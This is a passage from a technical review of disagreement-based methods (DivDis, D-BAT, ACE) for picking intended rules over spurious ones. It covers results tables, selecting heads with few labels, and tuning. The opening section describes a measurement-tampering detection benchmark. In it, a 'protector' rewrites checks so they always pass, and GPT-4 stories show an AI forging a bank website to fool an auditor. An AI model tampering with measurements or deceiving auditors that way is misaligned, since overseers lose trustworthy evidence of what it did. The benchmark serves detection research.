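Daniels and colleagues used two of the four datasets. "Diamond in a vault" consists of short Python programs in which a "robber" and a "protector" modify a list that initially contains a diamond. Three measurements check the list's highest shine, its highest hardness and whether its printed form contains the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the robber removes the diamond, but an equally hard rock in the list passes the hardness check, and the protector has rewritten the other two checks so that they always pass. The training data contain 5,000 trusted and 20,000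 untrusted programs, and 10% of the untrusted ones are fake positives.

"Generated stories" consists of stories that GPT-4 wrote about an AI with a profit target. An auditor checks the bank's website, calls the bank and analyzes the transactions. In some stories the AI plans to fool the auditor, for example with a forged website. GPT-4 also labels what the auditor would find and whether the AI really makes its profit, so even the "true" outcomes are GPT-4's estimates.

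The task has the same structure as the cows and camels example. The intended rule is "the outcome occurred" and the spurious rule is "all measurements are positive". The trusted examples serve as source data, where the two rules always agree, and the untrusted examples serve as the unlabeled set. The rules can conflict in only one way, because nobody tampers when the outcome occurred. Daniels and colleagues therefore gave ACE a single disagreement group, in which the measurement head answers "yes" and the outcome head answers "no". These fixed answers also identify the outcome head as the one to keep. They used ACE 0.1, which suits a fake positive rate of about 10%.

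They compared ACE and DivDis with three methods from the benchmark:

- The first baseline trains only on the trusted set to recognize positive outcomes.
- The second predicts whether all measurements are positive and relies on the model being less confident about fake positives.
- *Probing for evidence of tampering* uses cases in which the measurements contradict one another, as they would after a failed attempt at tampering. It trains a simple classifier on the model's internal features to tell these cases from trusted ones.

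Probing for evidence of tampering did best on both datasets, with an AUC of 0.985 on the diamond programs and 0.961 on the stories. ACE came within 0.01 of that on the diamond programs. On the stories, ACE was clearly better than the two baselines but did not match the probe. DivDis also beat the baselines but scored below ACE, especially on the stories. The scores are averages over eight runs.

The probe scored higher than the 0.95 and 0.86 that Roger and colleagues had reported for it. Daniels and colleagues suspect that small differences in the measurement predictor explain this, and they warn against comparing their numbers with the earlier ones. The same method's score on the stories shifted by 0.10, which suggests that modest gaps between methods could change if another lab repeated the experiments.

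ACE reached its scores with less information than the probe. Its loss uses no measurements from the untrusted set and doesn't need several measurements per example. However, Daniels and colleagues, following the benchmark, first trained a network to predict the measurements, and it is unclear from their description whether ACE's heads start from that network. If they do, the shared layers were already trained on the untrusted measurements.

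Daniels and colleagues suggest that ACE could be useful when an AI never leaves traces of a failed attempt, since the probe would have nothing to learn from, but they didn't test that case. According to Roger and colleagues, the benchmark's other two datasets, on text properties and the correctness of functions, contain no strong evidence of failed tampering, so they would have been a closer test. Those datasets are also harder. On function correctness, none of the original techniques performed nearly as well as a classifier trained on the true outcomes.

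A commenter on the forum post *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* objects that developers can't build robust, redundant measurements for most important tasks. This objection applies less to ACE than to the probe, because ACE can work with a single measurement. But ACE still needs trusted examples where that measurement is known to be right, and a reasonable estimate of how often it is wrong elsewhere.

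### Earlier versions and commercial interests

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, two of the ACE paper's authors, work at Aligned AI, a company that partly funded the research. Gorman told Fortune (2023) that a patent for ACE was pending. No one appears to have independently replicated the 2025 results, so the evidence for ACE comes from people with a stake in it.

The company had shown results under the same name before it published the loss. In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman trained a classifier on photographs of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days, and it learned to tell them apart by brightness. Their algorithm then used unlabeled photographs to find a second classifier that recognized the tanks. The post gives no accuracy figures or technical details.

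*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applied ACE to a video game in which an agent has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the coin was placed at random, a standard agent reached it in 59.1% of levels, little more than the 55.5% for a program that always moved right. ACE used images from 50 new levels, without any reward information, to produce two candidate rewards, one for each goal. After a person chose the coin reward, an agent trained on it reached the coin in 71.7% of levels. An agent that used the average of both rewards, with no human choice, reached it in 65.4%.

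These numbers show that a second hypothesis can be useful for an agent as well as a classifier. But unlike the standard agent, the ACE agents also practiced on levels with randomly placed coins, which could explain some of the gain. The paper describes ACE only as "a proprietary algorithm", so it isn't clear whether the agents used the loss that Daniels and colleagues published two years later.

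## Do architecture, pretraining and the number of heads decide which rules are found?

The disagreement losses depend only on the heads' predictions, not on whether a head uses the bird, the background or some other feature, so many different sets of heads can have the same loss. Benoit and colleagues argue that disagreement alone doesn't lead to the intended rule, and that the choice of network largely determines which set training finds.

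There are $2^{1199}$ ways to assign two labels to the 1,199 unlabeled images for Waterbirds-CC, a number with 361 digits. A network flexible enough to produce any labeling could fit all the source labels and still label the unlabeled images in any of these ways. Covering these labelings with heads that differ at random would take exponentially many heads.

The earlier proof that every head can be wrong extends to more than two classes. If the number of classes $q$ is prime and the number of unlabeled inputs $n$ is a power of $q$, there can be $qn-1$ heads such that any two agree on at most $1/q$ of the inputs and none is more accurate than chance ($1/q$). With three classes and nine inputs, there can be 26 such heads.

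In practice, two heads are often enough, so *inductive bias* must be narrowing the choice of rules along with the loss. Inductive bias is a network's tendency to learn some rules more readily than others, and it depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the training procedure. Simplicity bias is one example.

### Rules that suit the network but fail the task

Benoit and colleagues measured the agreement score on Waterbirds using a ResNet-50 that started either from random weights or from weights pretrained on other photographs. The score shows how consistently networks generalize from a labeling. The random labeling in the table keeps the true source labels but assigns labels at random elsewhere.

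| Labeling | Agreement score | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0.84 | 100 |
| Random labels | 0.55 | 50 |
| D-BAT, random start | 0.89 | 25.3 |
| D-BAT, pretrained | 0.86 | 59.1 |
| DivDis, random start | 0.91 | 28.9 |
| DivDis, pretrained | 0.86 | 81.3 |

Every head had an agreement score at least as high as that of the true labels. But pretraining raised DivDis's worst-group accuracy by 52 points while its agreement score fell slightly. A network can learn a rule easily and consistently even if the rule has little to do with birds.

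### Ten networks compared

Benoit and colleagues then trained both methods from ten starting points. Six were ResNet-50s, which build features from small neighborhoods of pixels. Four were vision transformers (ViT-B/16), which divide an image into patches and relate every patch to every other.

One network of each type started from random weights. The other eight had been pretrained on ImageNet-1k, which contains photographs in 1,000 categories. Supervised pretraining uses the category labels, and the "robust" version also trains the network to classify images correctly despite small, deliberate changes to their pixels. Self-supervised pretraining uses tasks that need no labels, such as filling in hidden patches (MAE) or recognizing that two altered images come from the same photograph (MoCo-v2 and SimCLRv2).

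The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC and average accuracy on Office-Home, in percent. The ERM model is also D-BAT's first model. The D-BAT columns show its second model, and the DivDis columns show the better of two heads.

| Network and pretraining | Waterbirds-CC: ERM | D-BAT | DivDis | Office-Home: ERM | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 8.6 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 10.4 | 9.5 | 7.0 |
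| ResNet-50, SwAV | 7.0 | 22.6 | 20.4 | 20.6 | 21.3 | 23.1 |
| ResNet-50, SimCLRv2 | 9.2 | 15.4 | 22.5 | 43.9 | 46.1 | 39.6 |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | 35.6 | 36.1 | 49.4 | 25.2 | 27.1 | 28.3 |
| ResNet-50, robust | 20.9 | 49.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 | 55.5 | 51.4 |
| ResNet-50, supervised | 30.1 | 67.7 | 70.5 | 58.3 | 58.2 | 55.9 |
| ViT, none | 13.5 | 8.6 | 7.8 | 5.1 | 8.1 | 9.4 |
| ViT, MAE | 11.9 | 55.5 | 38.9 | 61.2 | 61.9 | 47.9 |
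| ViT, DINO | 9.2 | 47.6 | 11.2 | 55.5 | 61.6 | 10.3 |
| ViT, supervised | 33.1 | 57.2 | 22.7 | 75.9 | 79.2 | 70.7 |

On Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT scores 10.5 points lower with its second-best network than with its best, and DivDis scores 21.1 points lower. Both methods do best with the supervised ResNet-50, which the original DivDis and D-BAT papers used for Waterbirds. Their results on that benchmark therefore come from the most favorable of these ten networks.

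Even with that network, DivDis reached 70.5%, compared with the published 82.4%. Differences in setup may explain some of the gap. Benoit and colleagues turned off the random image alterations that DivDis normally uses in training, and they used the standard copy of Waterbirds rather than the version Lee and colleagues had rebuilt.

Pretraining matters even when the architecture stays the same. Among ResNet-50s, D-BAT's scores on Waterbirds-CC range from 15.0% to 67.7%. ImageNet's categories include dozens of kinds of bird, so supervised pretraining teaches the network features that distinguish them. That could explain the advantage of supervised pretraining, although the supervised ViT scored only 22.7% with DivDis, below its ERM score.

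The two datasets support different conclusions. On Office-Home, the best network beats the second best by 17.3 points with D-BAT and 14.8 with DivDis, but also by 14.7 with ERM, so one would expect most of this sensitivity from any classifier trained on the dataset. Training for disagreement makes little difference there. D-BAT's second model never beats its first by more than 6.1 points, and DivDis scores below ERM with seven of the ten networks.

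On Waterbirds-CC, by contrast, the two best ERM scores are only 2.5 points apart, but the gain from disagreement varies widely. With MoCo-v2, the second D-BAT model improves on ERM by half a point. With MAE, which has one of the lower ERM scores, it improves by almost 44 points. A designer couldn't have predicted either gain from the ERM scores.

ImageNet accuracy is also a poor guide to which network will work best. MAE had the highest ImageNet accuracy after fine-tuning, but it was never the best network for DivDis or D-BAT. DINO had the third-highest accuracy, but DivDis failed with it on both datasets. Benoit and colleagues suggest giving each head a different architecture and pretraining method, or finding a way to choose a good network automatically, but they tested neither idea.

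### The best network depends on the unlabeled set

Benoit and colleagues also showed that changing only the unlabeled images can reverse which of two networks succeeds. They compared a ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simpler network whose design doesn't account for which pixels are neighbors.

The intended rule split the ten CIFAR-10 categories into two groups of five. The researchers took two spurious rules from Atanov and colleagues (2022), who had searched for ways of dividing these photographs that networks learn easily. One spurious rule suited the MLP and the other suited the ResNet18. To strengthen each match, the researchers trained both networks and replaced the rules' labels outside the source data with the networks' predictions.

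All three rules agreed on the roughly 12,000 source images. The researchers then built two unlabeled sets of about 24,000 images. In set A, the MLP's rule was wrong on every image and the ResNet18's rule was wrong on half. In set B, it was the other way round. They trained D-BAT with both networks on both sets:

| Unlabeled set | Network | Error rate of the rule it learns first | Test accuracy (%) |
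|---|---|---|---|
| A | MLP | 100% | 89.2 |
| A | ResNet18 | 50% | 56.7 |
| B | MLP | 50% | 55.4 |
| B | ResNet18 | 100% | 77.0 |

The mix rate explains the result. The two networks learn different spurious rules first, so the same set can have a different mix rate for each. Set A has a mix rate of 1 for the MLP, which is ideal for D-BAT, and 0.5 for the ResNet18.

The ResNet18 has an accuracy of 0.5. The source labels constrain it less in set A than they would with cows and camels, where half of the unlabeled pictures look like source pictures. Every source image satisfies all three rules, but no image in set A does. A flexible second model can therefore fit the source labels and still contradict the first model on every unlabeled image, which makes it right half the time.

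Mutual information wouldn't solve this problem. In set A, the intended rule and the MLP's rule give opposite answers on every image, and both are independent of the ResNet18's rule. If the ResNet18's second head learned the MLP's rule, it would have the same loss as if it had learned the intended rule, but it would always be wrong.

When the researchers repeated the experiment with a vision transformer and a ResNet18, the effect was weaker. On the set that favored the transformer, the transformer scored 76.4% and the ResNet18 scored 58.1%. On the other set, the ResNet18 scored 79.0%, but the transformer still reached 68.1%. The researchers designed all these sets with full knowledge of each network's bias, so the experiment shows that reversals can happen but not how often. They tested only D-BAT, though they expect DivDis to behave similarly.

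### Does a third head help?

Benoit and colleagues tested whether using more heads, up to five, could make up for a poorly chosen network. They used the second-best network for each method and dataset. For each number of heads, the D-BAT rows in the table give the accuracy of the newest model in the sequence, and the DivDis rows give that of the best head in the network. The Waterbirds-CC scores are for the worst group.

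| Method and dataset | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT, Waterbirds-CC | 57.1 | 45.0 | 45.5 | 44.5 |
| DivDis, Waterbirds-CC | 49.4 | 51.7 | 49.6 | 48.4 |
| D-BAT, Office-Home | 61.9 | 62.6 | 60.8 | 61.7 |
| DivDis, Office-Home | 55.9 | 54.6 | 53.6 | 53.1 |

No extra head brought a meaningful gain. With D-BAT on Waterbirds-CC, the later models were about 12 points worse than the second.

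D-BAT's loss makes this likely whenever there are only two classes. Suppose the first model classifies by the background and the second by the bird, both with full confidence. On a waterbird on land, the third model must agree with one of them. If it gives "waterbird" a probability of $p$, its average agreement loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\ln p + \ln(1-p)\big)$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.5$. Training therefore pushes the third model toward uncertainty on conflict inputs. On matching inputs, the first two models agree and are right, so the loss rewards the third for being wrong.

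DivDis has a different problem with many heads. Benoit and colleagues trained it on Waterbirds-CC with up to 64 heads, starting from the supervised ResNet-50, and the best head got worse as the number of heads grew. Their early investigation suggests that with more than about eight heads, training no longer minimizes the disagreement loss well, because the loss averages over all pairs of heads.

The objective, as they write it, sums the source losses over the heads but averages the disagreement loss over pairs of heads. The disagreement term's push on each head is therefore proportional to $1/K$ for $K$ heads, so with 64 heads it is 1/32 as strong as with two. They suggest penalizing the most similar pair instead of averaging over all pairs.

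### Four features in one image

The collage task, in which any of four small pictures predicts the source label, gives a different answer. The unlabeled collages combine the pictures at random. Lee and colleagues trained DivDis with two and four heads at two image sizes, and reported the best head's accuracy for each feature, in percent:

| Heads | Image size | Digit | House number | Clothing | CIFAR object |
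|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 × 16 | 98.1 | 66.5 | 62.5 | 51.5 |
| 4 | 16 × 16 | 99.4 | 75.1 | 66.1 | 53.4 |
| 2 | 32 × 32 | 97.6 | 63.9 | 61.8 | 51.7 |
| 4 | 32 × 32 | 96.5 | 73.0 | 69.2 | 52.7 |

Going from two heads to four added about nine points on house numbers at both sizes, and four to seven points on clothing. The paper doesn't report how much these scores vary between runs, but chance is a less likely explanation because the pattern is the same at both sizes.

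With two heads, one clearly learned the digit. The other either blended the house number with the clothing or learned different features in different runs. The loss allows a blend because any rule that doesn't use the digit is independent of the digit head, including one that predicts from the majority of the other three features.

Extra heads increase the mutual-information penalty on such a blend. If a third head used only the house number, it would agree with the majority rule on 75% of the unlabeled collages, and the mutual information between the two would be 0.13. If four heads each used a different feature, every pair would have zero mutual information. Additional heads therefore help separate the features already in use, as well as learning further ones.

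This is consistent with the results on Waterbirds-CC, where only the bird and the background are known to predict the label, so a third head has no obvious third feature to learn. The measurements also differ, since Benoit and colleagues scored the best head on a single intended rule, while Lee and colleagues scored four possible rules separately. On the collages, two heads would be enough if the intended feature were the digit, but four would be clearly better if it were the house number.

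The collage results show that two heads aren't always enough. Lee and colleagues write that using the correct number of heads is crucial, but they knew how many features they had put into the images. A designer working with ordinary photographs usually doesn't know how many features they contain. Even four heads barely beat chance on the CIFAR objects, so having enough heads doesn't guarantee the network will learn the hardest feature.

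### Making the gradients differ

The collages come from Teney and colleagues, whose method needs no unlabeled set. It compares how the models' scores would change if the input changed slightly, using only the labeled training images. For two models $i$ and $j$, Pagliardini and colleagues give the penalty on an input $x$ as

$$\delta_{ij}(x) = \nabla_h g_i(x) \cdot \nabla_h g_j(x)$$

Here $h$ is the list of features that a shared encoder, the first part of the network, computes from $x$, or the image itself if there is no encoder. $g_i$ is model $i$'s score for its predicted class, and the gradient $\nabla_h g_i$ gives how strongly that score responds to each feature. For every pair of models, training adds this penalty to the ordinary source losses.

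Suppose we describe a picture of a cow on grass with two numbers, one for how cow-like the animal is and one for how grassy the background is. A model that uses only the animal has the gradient $(1, 0)$, and one that uses only the background has $(0, 1)$. The dot product of these gradients is 0, while for two copies of either model it is 1. We can therefore tell from the gradients that the two models use different features, even though no training picture shows a cow on sand.

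The method aims for perpendicular gradients, whose dot product is zero. But the penalty as written is lowest when the gradients point in opposite directions, so the method relies on the source labels to discourage models from using a feature in opposite ways.

Two models can both classify by the background even when the product is zero, for example if one uses the grass on the left of the picture and the other uses the grass on the right. Larger images offer more opportunities for this.

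That fits what happened when Lee and colleagues reran the method on the collages. The table compares their reruns with the scores that Teney and colleagues had published, in percent:

| Gradient method | Image size | House number | Clothing | CIFAR object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 networks, published | 16 × 16 | 82.1 | 59.6 | 55.8 |
| 16 networks, published | 16 × 16 | 72.1 | 64.6 | 58.4 |
| 8 networks, rerun | 16 × 16 | 70.0 | 56.3 | 50.9 |
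| 16 networks, rerun | 16 × 16 | 86.3 | 65.9 | 60.8 |
| 16 networks, rerun | 32 × 32 | 49.6 | 52.0 | 49.7 |

On the larger images, the gradient method found only the handwritten digit. But at the original size, the rerun with 16 networks beat four-head DivDis by 11 points on house numbers and 7 on CIFAR objects, and nearly matched it on clothing. DivDis therefore beats 16 networks on house numbers only when compared with their published score. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that the gradient method does better than DivDis on the original collages when it uses up to 96 models.

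Training those models takes a lot of compute, because each is a separate network and the penalty covers every pair, of which there are 4,560 with 96 models. Sharing layers would reduce the compute, but even 32 heads on shared layers stayed at chance on everything except the digit.

The gradient method also did poorly with only two models. Lee and colleagues' version scored 33.4% on the worst group of Waterbirds-CC, no better than a plain ensemble. The method also failed with two heads on the paired digits, although Pagliardini and colleagues note that more heads might have helped. Both tests show that it needs more models than DivDis or D-BAT, but they give little evidence of how it performs with as many models as its designers intended.

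### Newer and larger networks

Pagliardini and colleagues point out that a fixed, pretrained encoder also limits the gradient method, because no model can use a feature that the encoder has discarded.

The same limit applies to a method in *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026). It freezes a pretrained spiking network, whose units communicate in brief pulses, and trains only a set of small heads attached to it. The method blurs each training image with a probability of 30%. It trains the heads to predict the correct labels for clean images and to give different predictions for blurred ones.

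The method is meant to detect unfamiliar inputs, so none of its heads needs to learn the intended rule. It would be poorly suited to finding that rule, because the animal and background still match in a blurred photograph of a cow on grass.

Nobody seems to have repeated the ten-network comparison with the much larger pretrained models now available. Their features may be better for recognizing birds, but may be equally good for recognizing backgrounds, cameras and lighting. The results with MAE and DINO give little reason to assume that a network with higher general accuracy will be better at finding the intended rule.

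## How is the right head chosen, and how many labels does it take?

DivDis produces several heads that fit the source labels about equally well, so choosing one requires information from outside those labels. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling the images on which the heads disagree most, labeling a random sample, or looking at which part of an image each head uses. These methods give the same final accuracy whenever they select the same head, so they differ mainly in how much work they take.

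### Labeling where the heads disagree

Active querying, the default in DivDis, scores each unlabeled image $x$ by the distance between the heads' predictions:

$$s(x) = \sum_{i \neq j} |f_i(x) - f_j(x)|$$

The designer labels the $m$ images with the highest scores and keeps the head that gets the most right. Suppose the animal head gives "cow" a probability of 0.95 for a cow on sand and the background head gives it 0.05. The predictions are 0.9 apart, so one label shows which head is right. For a cow on grass, both heads give 0.95, so a label would not help choose between them.

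With more than two heads, the score is higher for images that split the heads more evenly. If four confident heads split two against two, four pairs disagree, compared with three pairs when one head disagrees with the other three. An even split is also more useful, because one label then counts against half of the heads.

The choice of images to label depends on the trained heads, so labeling has to wait until training has finished, and a new training run may require new labels. A designer can instead label a random sample in advance and reuse it for every run, but many of those labels will be for matching inputs, on which good heads agree.

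Lee and colleagues found that, on the images of a digit above a vehicle, one actively chosen label was enough to pick the better head, as were 32 randomly chosen labels. The success of a single label is a little surprising, because if the vehicle head was right about 75% of the time and its mistakes were spread evenly, it would be right on only 75% of the images where the heads disagreed. Active querying probably did better because it selects images on which both heads are confident, and a good head's confident answers are more often correct.

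A single label is still risky if the labels contain errors. Some species in Waterbirds are mislabeled, and if the one labeled image showed such a bird, the head that classified it correctly would be rejected. Lee and colleagues used 16 labels for Waterbirds and the other realistic datasets.

### Looking at what each head uses

A person can choose a head by inspection, without any target labels. On the digit and vehicle images, anyone who knew that the vehicle mattered could choose the right head by comparing the heads' Grad-CAM maps for a single source image. Lee and colleagues suggest that a program could make this comparison for datasets that already have boxes or outlines around the objects, such as ImageNet and COCO.

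This works best when the two features occupy different parts of the image, as a bird and its background do. Hair color and gender are harder to separate on a map of a face, and overall brightness can't be traced to any one part of a photograph.

Sometimes the task itself identifies the head, as in the measurement tampering experiments.

### A bound on random labels

Lee and colleagues prove how many random labels are enough to find the best of $N$ heads. Let $\Delta$ be the gap in target accuracy between the best head and the second best, and let $\delta$ be the acceptable probability of choosing wrongly. The number of labels is

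$$m = \frac{2(\ln 2N - \ln \delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

The proof starts from the fact that the best head is selected if every head's accuracy on the sample is within $\Delta/2$ of its true accuracy. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true average, bounds the probability of a larger error by $2e^{-m\Delta^2/2}$ for each head. Summing over all $N$ heads bounds the probability that any of them has such an error by $2Ne^{-m\Delta^2/2}$. Setting this bound equal to $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives the formula.

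For two heads, 95% confidence and a gap of 0.3, the calculation is

$$m = \frac{2(1.386 + 2.996)}{0.09} \approx 97.4$$

so 98 labels are enough. With 20 heads and the same gap, the number rises only to 149. The gap matters much more, because halving it quadruples the number of labels. With many similar heads the gap may be tiny, and the bound then demands a huge sample to avoid a mistake that would cost almost nothing.

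The bound is also very cautious for two heads. It allows for separate errors in their measured accuracies, although both heads are tested on the same images and those on which they agree cancel out of the comparison. If one head follows the intended rule perfectly and the other the spurious rule, the gap equals the mix rate, and a single labeled conflict input is enough to choose between them.

| Mix rate | Random labels for a 95% chance of at least one conflict input | Random labels according to the bound |
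|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 36 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 98 |
| 0.1 | 29 | 877 |
| 0.05 | 59 | 3,506 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 87,641 |

Active querying would need one label in every row, as long as the unlabeled set contained a conflict input. Its advantage over random querying is therefore largest when conflict inputs are rare. The digit and vehicle experiment was an easy case for random querying because its mix rate was 0.5.

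The bound doesn't apply to active querying, because Hoeffding's inequality requires labels drawn independently from the target distribution. Active querying selects images on which the heads disagree, and accuracy on those images can differ greatly from overall accuracy. In a two-class task, if two heads disagree on every selected image, their accuracies on those images add up to 100%, whatever their accuracies elsewhere. One head can also be more accurate than the other on the images where they disagree most, but less accurate where they disagree only mildly.

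### Four labels against 128

A designer could train on the extra labels instead of using them to choose a head. Lee and colleagues compared DivDis with ERM and DFR on Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC, using budgets of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 labeled target images. They added only images from the minority groups to ERM's training set.

DFR, which retrains only the last layer, used the labels much more efficiently than ERM, but DivDis did better still, even with random querying.

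One reason four labels could beat 128 is that choosing between two heads only requires answering a yes-or-no question, while retraining the last layer of a ResNet-50 requires setting weights for 2,048 features. If the 128 images were added to ERM's training data, they would make up only 2.7% of the Waterbirds-CC training set. That is about half the share of exceptions in ordinary Waterbirds, where ERM already does poorly on the worst group.

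The methods didn't have the same information. DivDis also trained on the unlabeled target images. ERM and DFR needed labels for the background as well as the bird, so that minority images could be picked out or the groups balanced.

More labels would also help DFR more than DivDis. Further labels can't improve DivDis's best head once a designer has found it, but DFR can keep using them to improve the last layer. On ordinary Waterbirds, where the validation set allows a balanced sample of up to 532 images, DFR's published score is about seven points higher than DivDis's. The training data differ from those in Waterbirds-CC, but the result suggests that DivDis has an advantage only when few labels are available. Retraining the last layer is at least worth trying for a designer who can label several hundred images and their groups.

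### Can one classifier choose the labels?

Active learning usually uses a single classifier. The designer labels the inputs the classifier is least sure about, adds them to the training set and trains again. Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Active Learning of Robust Models* why this fails when the classifier has learned a spurious rule. The classifier can be confident and wrong about a photo of a waterbird on land, so the designer never labels that photo.

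Choosing which images to label by the entropy of a classifier's predictions, a common measure of uncertainty, can miss confident mistakes. If a classifier gives a waterbird on land a 95% probability of being a landbird, the entropy is 0.20. If it gives a blurred image a 50% probability, the entropy is 0.69, so the blurred image gets the label. Now suppose a second head recognizes the waterbird with 95% confidence and also gives the blurred image 50%. Active querying would choose the waterbird, because the two heads' predictions are 0.9 apart for the waterbird and identical for the blurred image.

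Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues keep the single classifier but use information about where each image came from, such as the camera or the country. They average the classifier's uncertainty over each source's images and request labels for images from the sources with the highest averages. Bird photographs from Spain and Portugal may show similar combinations of bird and background, while those from Iceland may show new ones. The researchers report better worst-group accuracy than with standard active learning.

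Averaging helps only if the model is, on average, more uncertain about conflict inputs than about matching ones. Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues prove this for a linear classifier and normally distributed data. In their two-dimensional illustration, the learned boundary depends on both features and passes through the regions where they conflict. A network that used only the background would be equally confident about a waterbird on land and a landbird on land, so averaging could not distinguish them. Comparing heads works even when both are confident, but one must have learned something besides the background.

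### When no head is right

Labels can only help choose among the trained heads, so they can't help if no head has learned the intended rule. Benoit and colleagues therefore treat training the heads as the critical stage. When they trained their vision transformer from random weights, even the better DivDis head did so badly on Waterbirds-CC that a perfect choice between heads couldn't help.

Active querying can hide this failure. Suppose one head follows the background and the other always gives the opposite answer. At a mix rate of 0.5, each is right on half of the images. If the 16 selected images were all conflict inputs, the reversed head would score 16 out of 16, and the designer would keep it despite its 50% accuracy overall.

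A random sample can reveal the problem. With 100 random labels, the standard error of the chosen head's average accuracy is at most five percentage points. Measuring accuracy on the worst group takes more labels. Waterbirds on land make up 11% of the Waterbirds validation set, so a random sample would need about 270 images to include 30 of them, and the standard error for that group could still be as high as nine points. A careful designer might therefore use a few actively selected labels to choose the head and then test it on a separate random sample.

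### Weighting heads instead of choosing one

Pagliardini and colleagues also mention using a weighted average of the models' predictions. Bayes' rule is one standard way to set the weights. For each labeled example, it multiplies each head's weight by the probability that head gave to the correct label, then rescales the weights to sum to one. Suppose the animal and background heads start with equal weights, and the first labeled image is a cow on sand. If the animal head gives "cow" a probability of 0.9 and the background head gives it 0.1, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1. After a second label to which the heads give the same probabilities, the weights are about 0.99 and 0.01. If the second label instead favored the background head to the same degree, the weights would be equal again.

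Taking a weighted average of the heads avoids discarding one because of a single bad label. But with two equally confident heads, the average gives the same answer as the head with the larger weight, so it can't be more accurate than that head. Weighting can help more with three or more heads, where several weaker heads can together outvote a stronger one, though it still can't supply a rule that none of the heads has learned.

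### Tuning the training

Before choosing a head, the designer has to set the loss weights and decide when to stop training. These decisions can take far more labels than choosing the head, because good settings may differ by only a few points. On ordinary Waterbirds, Lee and colleagues tried four values for each of DivDis's two loss weights, which gave 16 settings and 32 heads. If the best two heads were five points apart, finding the best one would take 5,724 random labels according to the bound. The bound is conservative, but 16 labels still could not reliably identify the best head. Actively chosen labels are also hard to reuse across settings, because each pair of heads disagrees on different images.

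Lee and colleagues argue that DivDis can be tuned without target labels. Across their settings, accuracy on held-out source data rose and fell with both average and worst-group accuracy on the target data. They found a similar pattern on CelebA.

Their comparison of tuning on worst-group accuracy with tuning on average accuracy also covered two other methods. CVaR DRO concentrates on the training examples with the highest losses, and LfF gives extra weight to examples that a deliberately biased network gets wrong. The table shows how many points of worst-group accuracy each method lost when tuned on the average:

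| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 13.9 | 28.3 |
| LfF | 33.9 | 52.8 |
| JTT | 24.2 | 40.5 |
| DivDis | 4.6 | 0 |

DivDis depends much less on group labels for tuning, although its CelebA score was low with or without them. The table does not include tuning on source accuracy, because its average accuracies come from labeled target images. The only evidence for tuning on source accuracy is the pattern across settings, which may partly arise because some settings damage training altogether and so lower every measure.

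The source data in these tests also contained exceptions to the spurious rule, so source accuracy gave some information about the intended rule. Under a complete correlation, it gives none. Daniels and colleagues make this objection and tested it on five datasets with complete correlations. They measured how well two kinds of loss on held-out data predicted errors on the target data:

| Method | Source loss alone | Source loss plus unlabeled loss |
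|---|---|---|
| DivDis | Almost no relationship | Depends on the mix rate |
| D-BAT | Strong relationship | Depends on the mix rate |
| ACE | Lower loss goes with more errors | Almost perfect relationship |

For DivDis, source accuracy may therefore be a reasonable guide when the training data contain exceptions, but there is little reason to trust it when they don't. D-BAT's result makes sense if its main failure is excessive disagreement, which also causes mistakes on source images. But we can't choose D-BAT's disagreement weight by source loss alone, because two ordinary models trained with a weight of zero could have the lowest loss.

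Pagliardini and colleagues avoided this problem by using labeled validation data. This gives direct evidence of accuracy on the validation distribution, but it needs many more labels than choosing between two finished models. Benoit and colleagues also selected models by validation accuracy, and they assumed a perfect choice between heads. Their scores show what the methods can learn, but a user with 16 labels and no labeled validation set might do worse.

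Daniels and colleagues argue that DivDis and D-BAT lack a principled way to choose settings without target labels. Their own criterion is the total loss on held-out data, with the unlabeled loss always given a weight of 1. If they used the training weight, a setting could get a lower validation loss simply by giving disagreement less weight. The criterion suits ACE because ACE's unlabeled loss is close to an ordinary classification loss when the selected images really are conflict inputs.

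This is the best evidence for tuning without target labels under a complete correlation, but it comes only from ACE's developers. They measured accuracy on both the intended and the spurious labels, so a low validation loss suggests that the heads have separated the two rules. It doesn't show which head to keep, and heads that disagree because of an unrelated feature could also have a low loss.

The same loss can help set ACE's assumed minimum mix rate. Suppose the heads have learned the correct rules and give their answers 99% probability on the earlier batch of ten images. At an assumed rate of 0.4, ACE selects exactly the four conflict inputs, and the average loss is 0.02. At 0.6, it must add a matching input to each group, and the average loss rises to 1.55. The designer can try several rates and keep the highest one before the loss rises sharply.

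Daniels and colleagues found a very clear signal on the two synthetic image datasets and a moderate one on Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC. But the method takes many training runs and needs a cutoff for how large a rise is too large. They describe their cutoff in one place as the 20th percentile of the validation loss and in another as 20% of its range. They chose it using the true mix rates and test results, so we don't know how well it would work on a new dataset.

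## What can disagreement show when no head is chosen?

A designer with no target labels can keep all the heads and treat their disagreement as a warning that the source labels don't determine the answer. For a photograph of a cow on sand, a head that classifies by the animal and one that classifies by the background give opposite answers. If they are equally confident, their predictions average to 50%, and the system can pass the photograph to a person.

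If disagreement serves as a warning, a person has to label every input on which the heads disagree, which can take more work than choosing a head. On the Waterbirds test set, a head that identified birds perfectly and one that identified backgrounds perfectly would disagree on half of the images. The heads can also agree on a wrong answer, because they may all rely on a spurious feature that the unlabeled set doesn't separate from the intended one.

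### D-BAT on unfamiliar images

Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT ensembles on images that have no correct label. In the first experiment, pairs of small networks learned to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, with the digits 2 to 9 as the unlabeled set. The researchers then combined a zero and a one pixel by pixel:

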